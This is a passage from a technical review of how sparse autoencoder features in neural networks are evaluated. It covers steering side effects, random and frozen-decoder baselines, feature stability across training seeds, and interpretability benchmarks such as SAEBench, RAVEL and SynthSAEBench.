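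For SSAEs, the result seems to follow from the set-up. They were trained on the last layer, where the linear probes are also applied, and a linear probe's output for the sum of two vectors is always the sum of its outputs for each vector. The finding is more informative for the other SAEs, which were trained on a middle layer, because the edit passes through several nonlinear layers before it reaches the probe.

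Additive side effects are at least predictable, and it may be possible to cancel them. In the example, slightly lowering the positive feature while raising the science feature could keep sentiment constant. This also requires the effects to shrink in proportion to steering strength and to reverse when the feature is lowered, which the test on pairs doesn't establish.

### Features that detect and features that control

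One reply to these results is that the evaluators steered the wrong features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which detect a pattern in the text, from output features, which affect what the model writes next. The feature that correlates most with a label tends to be an input feature.

They start with the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder direction most strongly promotes when they apply the model's output layer to it. The *input score* is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that are on this list. For the *output score*, they give the model a neutral prompt ("In my experience,"), amplify the feature, and measure how much the top-ranked token on the list gains:

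$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{original}}, \qquad P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p,$$

where $p$ is the token's probability, $r$ is its rank among all tokens, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary.

One feature in Gemma fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Amplifying it moderately had no clear effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". Another feature had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81 for words such as "hair". Steering with it produced fluent sentences about a girl's hair.

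Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores, those in the last third had high output scores, and those in between were low on both. Removing features with low output scores raised the average number of target words in the generated text from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. That test favours their method, because the target words come from the same list used to compute the output score.

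AxBench, a separate steering benchmark, gives a more independent check. For Gemma-2-9B, filtering raised the score from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31. The researchers report a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare against lower SAE scores from AxBench's developers, so only part of the improvement comes from the filter.

The distinction explains why a feature that matches a concept perfectly may do little when steered, but not why steering affects other concepts. Mueller and colleagues repeated their experiment with features chosen by gradient, a method that should find features that control the output. The effects were generally much larger, but selectivity and independence were slightly lower. This makes sense because neither the gradient nor the output score penalises a feature for changing other concepts. To find a feature that controls only one concept,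 an evaluator would have to count off-target effects against a feature when selecting it.

### Effects that vary with the input

Even a carefully chosen feature may not have the same effect on every input. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed each feature they studied in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in Gemma-2-2B's output. Only a few features changed the output in a consistent direction across contexts.

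Features associated with stored facts, such as which country a city is in, often had effects that fell into a small number of directions. Features associated with operations, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, had mostly scattered effects. A copying feature can do the same job in every prompt and still promote a different word each time, because the word to copy changes.

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) measures these two problems separately. A feature's *stability* is how consistent the direction of its effect is across contexts, and its *collateral spread* is how many other features change and by how much. Averaging can hide both problems. For example, if steering an age feature makes half of the recordings look more abnormal and the other half less abnormal by the same amount, the average off-target effect is zero. An evaluator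 should therefore measure the change on each recording and report the spread of these changes as well as their mean.

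## Checking the score against baselines

A matching, exclusivity or steering score is hard to interpret by itself. A dictionary with thousands of features will match some concepts by luck, and a feature that rarely fires can't match many concepts, whether or not it has been trained. Evaluators therefore repeat the scoring on baselines that lack some part of a trained SAE. If a baseline scores just as well, the missing part can't explain the result.

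### What each baseline rules out

| Baseline | How to build it | What a better score for the trained SAE rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random activations | Replace the features' activations with random ones | The labels and the matching procedure produce the score by themselves |
| Shuffled labels | Keep the trained features and reassign the labels among patients | The features match the labels by chance |
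| Untrained SAE | Run the real activations through an SAE with random weights | Random combinations of the activations are enough |
| Frozen decoder | Fix the decoder at random directions and train only the encoder | Sparsity and a trained encoder are enough |
| Raw activation dimensions | Score each number in the activation vector as if it were a feature | The model's neurons already match the concepts equally well |
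| Supervised probe | Train a classifier on the labels | Nothing, because it serves as an upper bound |

Random activations ignore the input, so they are the easiest baseline to beat. Shuffling the labels is a better test for chance matches because it keeps the real features and the correlations between them. The evaluator should keep each patient's labels together when shuffling, because shuffling age and abnormality separately would remove their correlation. Fewer features would then match both labels by chance than in the real data.

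An untrained SAE is harder to beat because its features still depend on the input. If a concept strongly affects the activations, some random combinations of those activations will correlate with it. An SAE with a frozen random decoder is even harder to beat. Its decoder directions stay random, but its encoder learns which inputs should activate each one, so a feature can still fire on a consistent set of inputs. If this baseline scores as well as a fully trained SAE, the score is no evidence that the trained SAE has learned the right directions, which matter for steering. The trained features could still be meaningful.

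The probe shows how much of a concept the activations contain. If even a probe performs at chance, a feature may be missing because the model doesn't represent the concept, rather than because the SAE failed to learn it.

### Five metrics on trained, untrained and random features

Klotz and colleagues tested whether five metrics could distinguish trained SAEs from an untrained TopK SAE and from random activations. They used CLIP activations and pooled trained SAEs of all types and sizes. Two of the metrics, MATCHScore and TAPAScore, were their own. The others were the classifier-based Feature Monosemanticity Score, the label-free MonoSemanticity score, and CKNNA, which measures whether inputs with similar activations also have similar features.

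| Metric | Birds (CUB) | Everyday scenes (COCO) |
|---|---|---|
| MATCHScore | Clearly lower for untrained and random | Clearly lower for untrained and random |
| TAPAScore | Near zero for untrained and random | Near zero for untrained and random |
| Feature Monosemanticity Score | Little difference | Separates trained SAEs from the other two |
| MonoSemanticity score | Little difference | Little difference |
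| CKNNA | Lower for random, but higher for untrained than for trained | Lower for random, but higher for untrained than for trained |

Klotz and colleagues conclude that only their own two metrics pass. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the two monosemanticity scores, which rate single features. They averaged these scores over the whole dictionary, and they acknowledge that the scores were not designed for this. An average can hide an improvement in a few features. If training raised the scores of 50 features out of 1,000 from 0.5 to 0.9 and left the rest unchanged, the average would rise by only 0.02. The scores could still help find those 50 features.

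With some image encoders, even a feature that fires on random images can get a high MonoSemanticity score. The score is a weighted average of the similarity between pairs of images, so such a feature scores about the average similarity across all pairs. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* reports that this average is 0.52 for CLIP and 0.07 for DINOv3. A score of 0.55 would therefore be close to the random baseline with CLIP but far above it with DINOv3.

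CKNNA probably fails because random combinations of activations roughly preserve the distances between inputs, so an untrained SAE can keep similar inputs together without having learned any concepts. TAPAScore, by contrast, is near zero for untrained features. They may respond to an edit, but they are about as likely to switch on as off, so the responses cancel out.

The comparison did not include a frozen decoder, so it doesn't show whether MATCHScore and TAPAScore would pass that harder test.

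### Partly random SAEs on language models

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the harder test on other metrics. They trained SAEs and three partly random versions of them on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. One version had a frozen decoder, another had a frozen encoder, and the third had a "soft-frozen" decoder, whose directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

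These baselines came close to the trained SAEs on every metric. They scored 0.87 against the SAEs' 0.90 for automatic interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probes using only a few features, 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts in the model, and 0.79 against 0.85 for explained variance. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites a related finding by Heap and colleagues that even SAEs trained on language models with random weights can get plausible automatic descriptions.

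The soft-frozen decoder can still learn a good deal, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 to a new, learned direction. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space have an average absolute cosine of only about 0.02. The fully frozen decoder is therefore the clearer test of whether learned directions matter.

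Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They gave the SAEs the right dictionary size and sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, all four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions. TopK recovered 43%. The SAEs found almost only the most common directions, so they may miss features for rare concepts, such as a rare disease.

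### Satellite images and the frozen decoder

Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared an exclusivity count against a frozen-decoder baseline. They studied AlphaEarth, a Google model that summarises a year of satellite observations of each 10-metre pixel of land in 64 numbers. Their main SAE was a Matryoshka SAE with 1,024 features, with an average of 16 active per pixel.

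The concepts came from 14 published maps of land cover, land use, soil, roads and landforms. The maps overlap and partly contradict each other, so the researchers sorted the maps' classes into 20 groups, such as "water" and "cropland". They counted a feature as aligned with a group if its AUROC for any class in the group was at least 0.65. An AUROC of 0.35 or less also counted, because a feature can mark a class by being inactive where that class is present.

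By this standard, a raw dimension aligned with a median of 12 of the 20 groups, while 88% of the SAE's live features aligned with at most one. But most of these features aligned with none, and the frozen decoder did equally well. The table's breakdown for the frozen decoder follows from its total of 234 aligned features.

| | Trained SAE | Frozen decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Live features | 672 | 974 |
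| Aligned with at most one group | 88% | 89% |
| Aligned with none | 80% | 76% |
| Aligned with exactly one | 8% | 13% |
| Aligned with two or more | 12% | 11% |
| Exactly one, as a share of aligned features | about 40% | about 54% |

Benson and colleagues count a feature as live if its AUROC exceeds 0.51 for at least one class. The 352 features they left out of the trained dictionary may therefore include some that fire but do not match any class.

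The trained SAE looks worst in the last row. Of its 136 features that aligned with any group, most aligned with several. Some of this overlap comes from correlated labels, since peat soils occur in wetlands and riverside forests occur in valleys, and the count does not correct for this. But the frozen decoder was scored on the same labels, and a larger share of its features were separable.

For each of 13 groups, the researchers also compared the most specific aligned SAE feature with the most specific aligned raw dimension. The SAE features aligned only with their own group, while the raw dimensions aligned with a median of eight groups. But the raw dimensions detected their own group better, with a mean AUROC of 0.84 against 0.75. A feature that is usually zero needs a recall of at least 0.68 to reach an AUROC of 0.84, which is difficult if the SAE has split a concept such as forest into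 several regional features.

### Why sparsity makes features look exclusive

A feature that is zero on most pixels can reach an AUROC of 0.65 for a class only if it fires on at least 30% of the pixels in that class or at least 30% of the pixels outside it. With 16 of 1,024 features active, the average feature fires on 1.6% of all pixels. Even if all of those pixels were in one class, they could cover 30% of it only if the class made up no more than about 5% of the data. A feature must fire much more often than average to match a common class such as forest, and more often still to match two separate classes.

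Most features fire too rarely to match any class, so they can't count as entangled. This is true whatever their directions are, so a frozen decoder gets the same benefit. A raw dimension, however, has a value on every pixel, so it can be weakly related to a dozen classes and pass the threshold for all of them.

The effect is even clearer on two other satellite models, OlmoEarth and MMEarth, where the dictionaries had 4,096 features. With 192 active features on OlmoEarth and 80 on MMEarth, 94% and 98% of live features aligned with at most one group. With only 16 active, 98–100% aligned with no group, in both trained SAEs and frozen decoders. The dictionaries with 16 active features would rank as the best in the study by the share of features aligned with at most one group.

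Counting only features that align with exactly one group avoids this mistake, but on both models the frozen decoder still had about twice as many such features as the trained SAEs. The contrast with raw dimensions is real, but it shows the effect of sparsity rather than of learned concepts.

### What training did improve

Reconstruction improved most. With 16 active features, the best trained SAE left 2.7% of AlphaEarth's variance unexplained, compared with 22% for the frozen decoder.

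The number of classes covered also improved a little. A trained BatchTopK SAE had a feature with an AUROC of at least 0.60 for 140 of the 159 map classes, compared with 129 for the frozen decoder and 120 for an untrained dictionary. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences may partly be luck. The raw dimensions covered 151 classes, more than any of the three.

The average MonoSemanticity score was only slightly higher for trained SAEs than for the three SAEs that the researchers trained with frozen decoders. On AlphaEarth, a feature that fires equally everywhere would score 0.26. The frozen-decoder SAE averaged 0.44 and the fully trained BatchTopK SAE 0.47, so the frozen-decoder SAE achieved about 86% of the fully trained SAE's improvement over 0.26.

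Geographic labels also need their own version of the shuffled-label test, because neighbouring places tend to have the same climate and vegetation. Shuffling individual patches would break up the regions, and almost any regional feature would then look significant. Benson and colleagues found that three of their trained SAE's features fired mainly on tropical, dry-savanna and boreal woodland, and the places where these features were most active agreed well with independent climate and vegetation maps. In a stricter test, they used up to six features to divide all forest patches into types, then compared the result with 50 random divisions into compact regions of the same sizes. The SAE's division did not agree with the maps significantly better than the random ones did ($p$ = 0.14 and 0.31 for the two maps).

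### Dictionary size and chance matches

The matching score of Klotz and colleagues' untrained SAE rose steadily as the dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 features, on both datasets and with both image encoders, because a larger dictionary offers more candidates. The same thing happens with pure noise. If a label applies to half of 100 recordings and the features have random, normally distributed activations, the best of 128 features will typically correlate with the label at about 0.26, and the best of 4,096 at about 0.36.

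Scores that add up features are even more sensitive to dictionary size. Benson and colleagues tried one that counts each aligned feature as 1 divided by the number of groups it aligns with. For an untrained dictionary, the total rose from 16 with 64 features to 133 with 1,024. Divided by the number of features, the score instead fell from 0.25 to 0.13. Neither version allows a fair comparison between dictionaries of different sizes unless each dictionary has its own baseline. Benson and colleagues decided not to use the score, partly because the frozen decoder scored 167 and a trained BatchTopK SAE of the same size scored only 149.

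Models with vectors of different widths can't have both the same expansion ratio and the same dictionary size. With the same ratio, the EEG model REVE still gets a dictionary four times as large as SleepFM's. With the same dictionary size, the ratios differ, since 1,024 features are 16 times the width of AlphaEarth's vectors but only 1.3 times the width of a satellite model with 768 numbers per vector.

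The number of active features also makes models hard to compare. Sixteen features explain 97% of the variance in AlphaEarth but only 65% in OlmoEarth, which has 768 numbers per vector. No setting makes two models comparable in every respect, so it is fairer to compare how far each SAE exceeds a baseline that matches its dictionary size and sparsity.

### Whether the same features return after retraining

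SAE training starts from random weights set by a seed. Two SAEs trained on the same activations with different seeds can learn different features, so an evaluator may find a feature for "dementia" in one but not the other.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often features reappear across training runs by training 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active at a time. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a feature whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few were in between.

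The unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation. Removing them had little effect on reconstruction or on the model's predictions. But they were not pure noise, because as a group they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, though each SAE divided that region into different directions. If several correlated concepts lie in such a region, the seed could affect which of them share a feature.

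Stability also depends on the number of active features. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, after training on a billion tokens, about 64% of features were stable with 64 active, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. Allowing more active features can prevent an SAE from mixing correlated concepts, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found, but it may make the features less reproducible. Six statistics from a single run predicted stability with an AUROC of 0.87, so an evaluator can flag doubtful features without retraining.

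Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two models that represent whole texts as vectors. In SAEs with roughly 4,000 features, about 70% of the features had matches in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features. With principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions in data, the shared portion was usually zero and never above 15%.

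Their theory is that a dictionary learns the most common concepts first and adds rarer ones as it grows. This fits the other evidence well, since GPT-2's stable features fired more often and the SAEs in the artificial test mainly found the common directions. If the theory is right, matches for rare diseases are probably among the least reproducible results in a medical evaluation.

These studies mainly compare decoder directions. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) adds a stricter count that also requires the encoder directions to match. Evaluators who care about concepts should also repeat the whole matching procedure with several seeds, to see whether each concept has a feature with a similar score every time and how much the share of separable features varies.

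A stable feature can still be entangled. If old age and dementia are correlated in the data and the SAE has too few active features, every run may mix them in the same way.

### What to report with a score

For readers to interpret an exclusivity score, researchers should state:

- the model, the layer, any fine-tuning, the dictionary size and the number of active features per input
- the concept list and its groups, the number of positive examples for each concept, and how often the labels occur together
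- the matching criterion, its threshold, and whether they chose and scored features on separate patients or places
- the numbers of dead, unaligned, separable and entangled features, and the denominator of every percentage
- the same score for shuffled labels, the raw activations, and an untrained SAE and a frozen decoder of the same size and sparsity, with a supervised probe as the upper bound
- the range of scores over at least three seeds, for the trained SAE and for the random baselines
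- how many of the entangled features still match several concepts when the correlated labels are held fixed

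## Benchmarks that exist and what each one covers

Scores are hard to compare when each evaluator builds their own concept list, labels and baselines. Public benchmarks avoid this by fixing the data and the scoring. Most cover language models, and only a few test whether an SAE separates concepts that tend to occur together.

### Concept detection in SAEBench

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), the usual choice for language models, combines eight metrics and applies them to more than 200 SAEs of seven types. The SAEs have about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features and were trained on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M.

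One of the metrics, *sparse probing*, measures how well a few features predict a label. It uses 35 yes-or-no tasks from five text collections, such as deciding whether a biography describes a nurse or whether a text is in French. For each task, the evaluator averages every feature's activation over each text and picks the $k$ features whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples. A logistic regression on these features then classifies new texts. With $k$ = 1, 2 or 5, probes on SAE features clearly beat probes on the same number of raw activation dimensions, but the SAEs differed little from one another. Like Klotz and colleagues' matching score, sparse probing doesn't penalise a feature that matches several labels.

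SAEBench also has a test for *feature absorption*, which uses the first letters of words as concepts. The evaluator trains a probe for each letter on the original activations and uses its direction $p$ as the reference. Sparse probing identifies the main features for the letter, allowing for more than one in case the SAE has split the concept. If the main features account for less of $p$ than the activation contains, the score for that word is

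$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{other}} a_i\,(d_i \cdot p)}{\sum_{i \in \text{other}} a_i\,(d_i \cdot p) + \sum_{i \in \text{main}} a_i\,(d_i \cdot p)},$$

where $a_i$ is a feature's activation and $d_i$ its decoder direction. Suppose that for the word "short", the main "starts with S" feature contributes 2 and a feature specific to the word contributes 6. The absorption score is then 0.75. The earlier measure by Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues would have missed this case if the main feature still fired weakly.

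The published settings count any other active feature with a positive component along $p$, however small, so accidental overlaps between directions can add to the score, especially when many features are active. These overlaps can't be the main influence, though, because Karvonen and colleagues found less absorption in SAEs with more active features.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

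*Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) comes closest to testing entanglement between correlated concepts. It uses biographies labelled with a profession and a gender. For professors and nurses, it works like this:

1. Train a linear classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses. Gender and profession match perfectly in these examples, so the classifier learns both.
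2. Test it on a balanced set, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. A classifier that relied only on gender would be right half the time.
3. Train a separate probe for gender and find the $n$ features that contribute most to its output.
4. Set those features to zero and test the profession classifier again, without retraining it. Add the SAE's original reconstruction error back to the activations, so that only the chosen features change.
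5. Compare the improvement with the largest possible one:

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}} .$$

Here $A_{\text{base}}$ and $A_{\text{abl}}$ are the classifier's accuracies on the balanced set before and after the features are set to zero, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on profession directly. If the three values are 0.65, 0.83 and 0.95, the score is 0.18/0.30 = 0.60. If the dictionary instead has a single feature for "female nurse", setting it to zero removes information about both profession and gender, and accuracy might fall to 0.59, for a score of −0.20.

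Because the test set is balanced, a high score can't come from label correlation. However, the correlation in step 1 affects only the classifier. The SAE was trained on ordinary text, so SCR doesn't measure how its features would change if the concepts were more strongly correlated in its own training data. The coverage is also narrow, since SAEBench removes only gender from classifiers for four pairs of professions and sentiment from classifiers for four pairs of product categories.

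*Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) needs no correlated labels. It uses five professions and five product categories, with a probe for each. The evaluator sets the features most relevant to class $i$ to zero and measures how far the accuracy of every probe falls:

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i}\,(A_i - A_{i,i}) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}),$$

where $A_j$ is the accuracy of probe $j$ before the change and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy afterwards. (The published formula has the differences the other way round, which would give a good SAE a negative score.) If removing the "dentist" features costs the dentist probe 0.20 and the other probes 0.02 on average, dentist contributes 0.18. Since each biography has only one profession, TPP measures how well an SAE separates alternatives. An SAE that thoroughly mixed gender with profession could still score well.

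### Results by SAE type and dictionary size

Among Gemma-2-2B SAEs with 65,000 features, 40 to 200 of them active, Matryoshka SAEs did best on sparse probing, absorption, SCR, TPP and RAVEL (a test of changing single facts, described below), but reconstructed activations less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. ReLU SAEs did worst on absorption, SCR, TPP and RAVEL, but had the best single-feature probes when more than 200 features were active.

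Increasing the number of features from 4,000 to 65,000 generally improved reconstruction and automatic interpretability scores. Absorption became worse in every type of SAE, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. SCR fell for most types but rose for Matryoshka. Karvonen and colleagues suspect feature splitting, since a larger SAE may spread gender over more features than the test removes. But SCR still fell in most types whether the test removed 5 features or 500, so the number removed can't be the whole explanation. Absorption, SCR and TPP also became worse with more features in Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs with up to a million features.

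The Matryoshka advantage on SCR did not appear in Pythia-160M. The researchers say this may be because the model is too small to represent professions and demographics well.

### Synthetic activations with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so SAEBench's rankings can't be checked against them. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) instead generates artificial activations from 16,384 known directions in a 768-dimensional space. Earlier synthetic data, such as that in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), also had correlated features, arranged in groups of equal size.

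In SynthSAEBench, each true feature $i$ has a firing probability $p_i$. To decide which features fire together, the generator draws a normally distributed number for each one, with correlations given by a matrix $\Sigma$, and applies a threshold:

$$g \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma), \qquad z_i = 1 \ \text{ if } \ g_i > \Phi^{-1}(1 - p_i),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The threshold keeps each feature at about its intended frequency, whatever the correlations. For example, two independent features that each fire on 10% of inputs fire together on 1%. If their entry in $\Sigma$ is 0.5, they fire together on about 3.2%, but each still fires on 10%.

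The generator then switches off any feature whose parent is off, so that "poodle" can't fire without "dog". Finally, it gives the remaining features random strengths and adds up their directions. The standard version places 10,880 of the features in 128 such hierarchies and adds weak correlations.

The recommended SAEs have 4,096 features. None of the five SAE types tested fully recovered the true features. The best, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for supervised probes on the same activations. Stronger correlations raised the explained variance and slightly lowered F1, as expected from feature hedging. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their active features one at a time, explained the most variance but had poor F1 scores.

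The two F1 figures aren't fully comparable. The probes cover the 4,096 most common true features, while each SAE feature is scored against its best-matching true feature, so several SAE features can share a match. Some hedging is unavoidable when a dictionary has only a quarter as many features as the data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this ratio because they assume that SAEs for language models are always too narrow as well.

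The true feature directions in SynthSAEBench are random and nearly at right angles, even for features that often fire together. The benchmark can therefore measure how much an SAE mixes correlated concepts, but it doesn't cover models that already represent such concepts, for example age and disease, along overlapping directions.

### How far the SAEBench scores can be trusted

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) uses these artificial activations to audit SAEBench. Chanin, who co-authored both benchmarks, trained 35 SAEs and built artificial versions of three SAEBench metrics. He then compared how those metrics ranked the SAEs with how closely each SAE's decoder directions matched the true ones.

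| Metric | Setting | Rank correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 16 features, single true features | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing | 16 features, combinations of true features | 0.87 |
| TPP | 10 features removed | −0.03 |
| TPP | 500 removed | 0.60 |
| SCR | 10 removed | 0.65 |
| SCR | 100 removed | −0.15 |
| SCR | 500 removed | −0.64 |

Even with 10 features removed, SCR ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true directions, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This may be partly because SCR removes a fixed number of features. A perfect SAE needs only one or two features for the spurious concept, so the other eight or nine removals delete something else, possibly the concept the classifier should keep. Removing features only until the gender probe fails would avoid this.

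Chanin tracked four sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as they trained on real activations from Gemma-2-2B. Over training, targeted probe perturbation (TPP) scores fell in all four SAEs when 50 or more features were removed, and spurious correlation removal (SCR) scores fell in both BatchTopK SAEs when 10 were removed. He recommends against using either metric.

That advice seems right for comparing two good SAEs, but SCR can still distinguish a working SAE from a broken one. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a working SAE among its features, its SCR score fell from 0.21 to zero. The evidence that SCR's reliability depends on the data is weaker. SCR's correlation with true quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across variants of the artificial data, but each of the three new variants had only five trained SAEs.

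Random variation is a problem too. With 50 features removed, one Gemma Scope SAE had an average TPP score of 0.094, but two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to show a reliable difference. The required difference is 0.031 for SCR with 10 features removed, and 0.008 for sae-probes, a newer form of sparse probing, with five features. Sae-probes uses 113 tasks and chooses the strength of the probe's regularisation by cross-validation. Chanin found it the most reliable of the metrics he audited.

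However, sparse probing uses only the feature activations, so shuffling the decoder directions left its score almost unchanged (0.857 against 0.858). This helps explain why the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained with frozen random decoders scored almost as well as fully trained ones. An SAE with random weights and the same number of active features scored 0.744, so a score of 0.75 is almost no evidence that an SAE has learned anything.

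Matryoshka SAEs lead on SCR and TPP, and they also had the best F1 on the artificial data, where the right answers are known. They still led when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the depth of the data's built-in hierarchies, which might seem to favour them. Smaller differences are much less certain. Among four versions of the Matryoshka SAE, each trained with three seeds, only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

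### Changing a city's country but not its language

*RAVEL* (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models; Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity inside a model and leave the others alone. It covers 23 attributes of five kinds of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For each of its 3,552 cities, it lists the country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude.

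The test swaps feature values between prompts. To test the features for "continent", the evaluator runs the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and stores the values of those features at the city's name. The evaluator then runs "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces the feature values at "Paris" with the stored ones. If the features carry the continent, the answer changes from "Europe" to "Asia". After the same swap in the prompt "People in Paris speak", the answer should still be "French".

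The *cause* score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute to the new entity's value. The *isolation* score is the share that leave another attribute at its original value, averaged over the other attributes. The overall score is the average of the two:

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Isolation}) .$$

A correct result here has to combine "Asia" with "French", even though the attributes of real cities are strongly correlated. Features that encode both continent and language will fail, even if they predict each label well on its own.

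An intervention that did nothing would score about 0.50 overall. The test normally uses only prompts that the model answers correctly, so such an intervention would have an isolation score close to 1 and a cause score close to 0. On the language model Llama2-7B, the SAE did no better than this, scoring 0.486 on entities that the researchers had not used to select its features and 0.468 on new prompts. Replacing the whole activation vector scored about 0.40. The best method, which learns a subspace from examples of the desired outcome, scored 0.601 on the entities and 0.656 on the prompts.

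Some attributes stayed entangled under all five supervised methods, in particular country with language and latitude with longitude. Whether other attributes were entangled depended on the method. A subspace trained only to change the continent also changed the time zone in 62% of tests, but training it to preserve the other attributes as well mostly prevented this. Isolation also varied by layer. For "country", it rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16 with the best method.

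RAVEL can give a lower isolation score to a feature that encodes only a city's country. The country determines the continent, so if editing the feature makes the model place Paris in Japan, the model should also place it in Asia. If the model derives the continent from the country, the edit will change both answers, and the feature will lose isolation points. Pairs such as continent and language, where neither determines the other, are better evidence about entanglement.

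Later results look better. SAEBench includes a version of RAVEL for Gemma-2-2B, with three attributes of cities and three of Nobel laureates. On this version, Chanin measured a cause score of 0.676 and an isolation score of 0.736 for a Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 features, for an overall score of 0.706. The isolation score means that up to about a quarter of the answers about other attributes were wrong after the swap. The best supervised method scored 0.87 overall, so the SAE achieved a little more than half of that method's improvement over leaving the model unchanged.

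Better SAEs explain only part of the rise from 0.49 to 0.71. SAEBench also uses a different model and different attributes, and it chooses features with a mask trained on examples of the desired outcome, whereas Huang and colleagues used a linear classifier. The newer score measures what the best available group of features can do, not whether someone could find that group from labels alone.

RAVEL also passed the shuffled-decoder check, where its score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. It varied little between runs and was one of the few metrics that distinguished the four Matryoshka versions. It has the best supporting evidence of the SAEBench metrics that test interventions.

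### Contrasting stories, steering and circuits

*CE-Bench* (2025) scores the interpretability of SAE features using pairs of contrasting stories. It doesn't need a language model as a judge, so it is cheaper to run than automatic interpretability scores. Its results have a rank correlation of more than 0.70 with SAEBench's. This agreement makes CE-Bench useful for quick screening, but it isn't independent evidence of quality, because SAEBench's rankings are unreliable for similar SAEs.

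AxBench measures how well a method can detect a concept or steer a model's output towards it, not whether the method separates that concept from correlated ones. Steering towards "nurse" counts as a success if it produces fluent text about nurses, even if every nurse in the text is now a woman. Chanin notes that SAE features steered less well than simple prompting on AxBench. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests whether a method can locate the parts of a model, or the internal variable, responsible for its behaviour on a task. Locating one variable well doesn't show that a correlated variable has separate features.

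### How the benchmarks compare

The last three rows of the table are the EEG audit by Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues, the generated sentences of Mueller and colleagues, and the edited bird photographs of Klotz and colleagues. The benchmarks in the other rows all have public code.

| Benchmark | Domain | Concepts and their source | Is label correlation controlled? | Intervention | Baselines or reference scores |
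|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEBench: sparse probing | Language models | 35 tasks from labelled text collections (113 in sae-probes) | No | None | Raw dimensions, principal components |
| SAEBench: absorption | Language models | First letters, from spelling | No | None | Probe direction, principal components |
| SAEBench: SCR | Language models | Gender with professions, sentiment with product types; from biographies and reviews | Yes: complete when training the classifier, zero in the test | Set features to zero | Biased classifier, oracle classifier |
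| SAEBench: TPP | Language models | Five professions and five product types, from the same sources | No: one class per text | Set features to zero | Probes before the intervention |
| RAVEL | Language models | 23 attributes of five kinds of entity, from existing datasets | Not in the data, but the swap separates the attributes | Swap features between prompts | Full replacement, principal components, supervised methods |
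| CE-Bench | Language models | Contrasts between paired stories | Depends on how closely each pair matches | Contrast in the text | SAEBench results |
| SynthSAEBench | Artificial activations | 16,384 known directions | Yes: adjustable | None | Supervised probes |
| EEG audit | EEG models | Five clinical labels | No | Clamp features to group averages | Clamping in random order |
| Four-concept sentences | Language models | Four concepts from a grammar | Yes: adjustable | Amplify features | Supervised probes, public SAEs |
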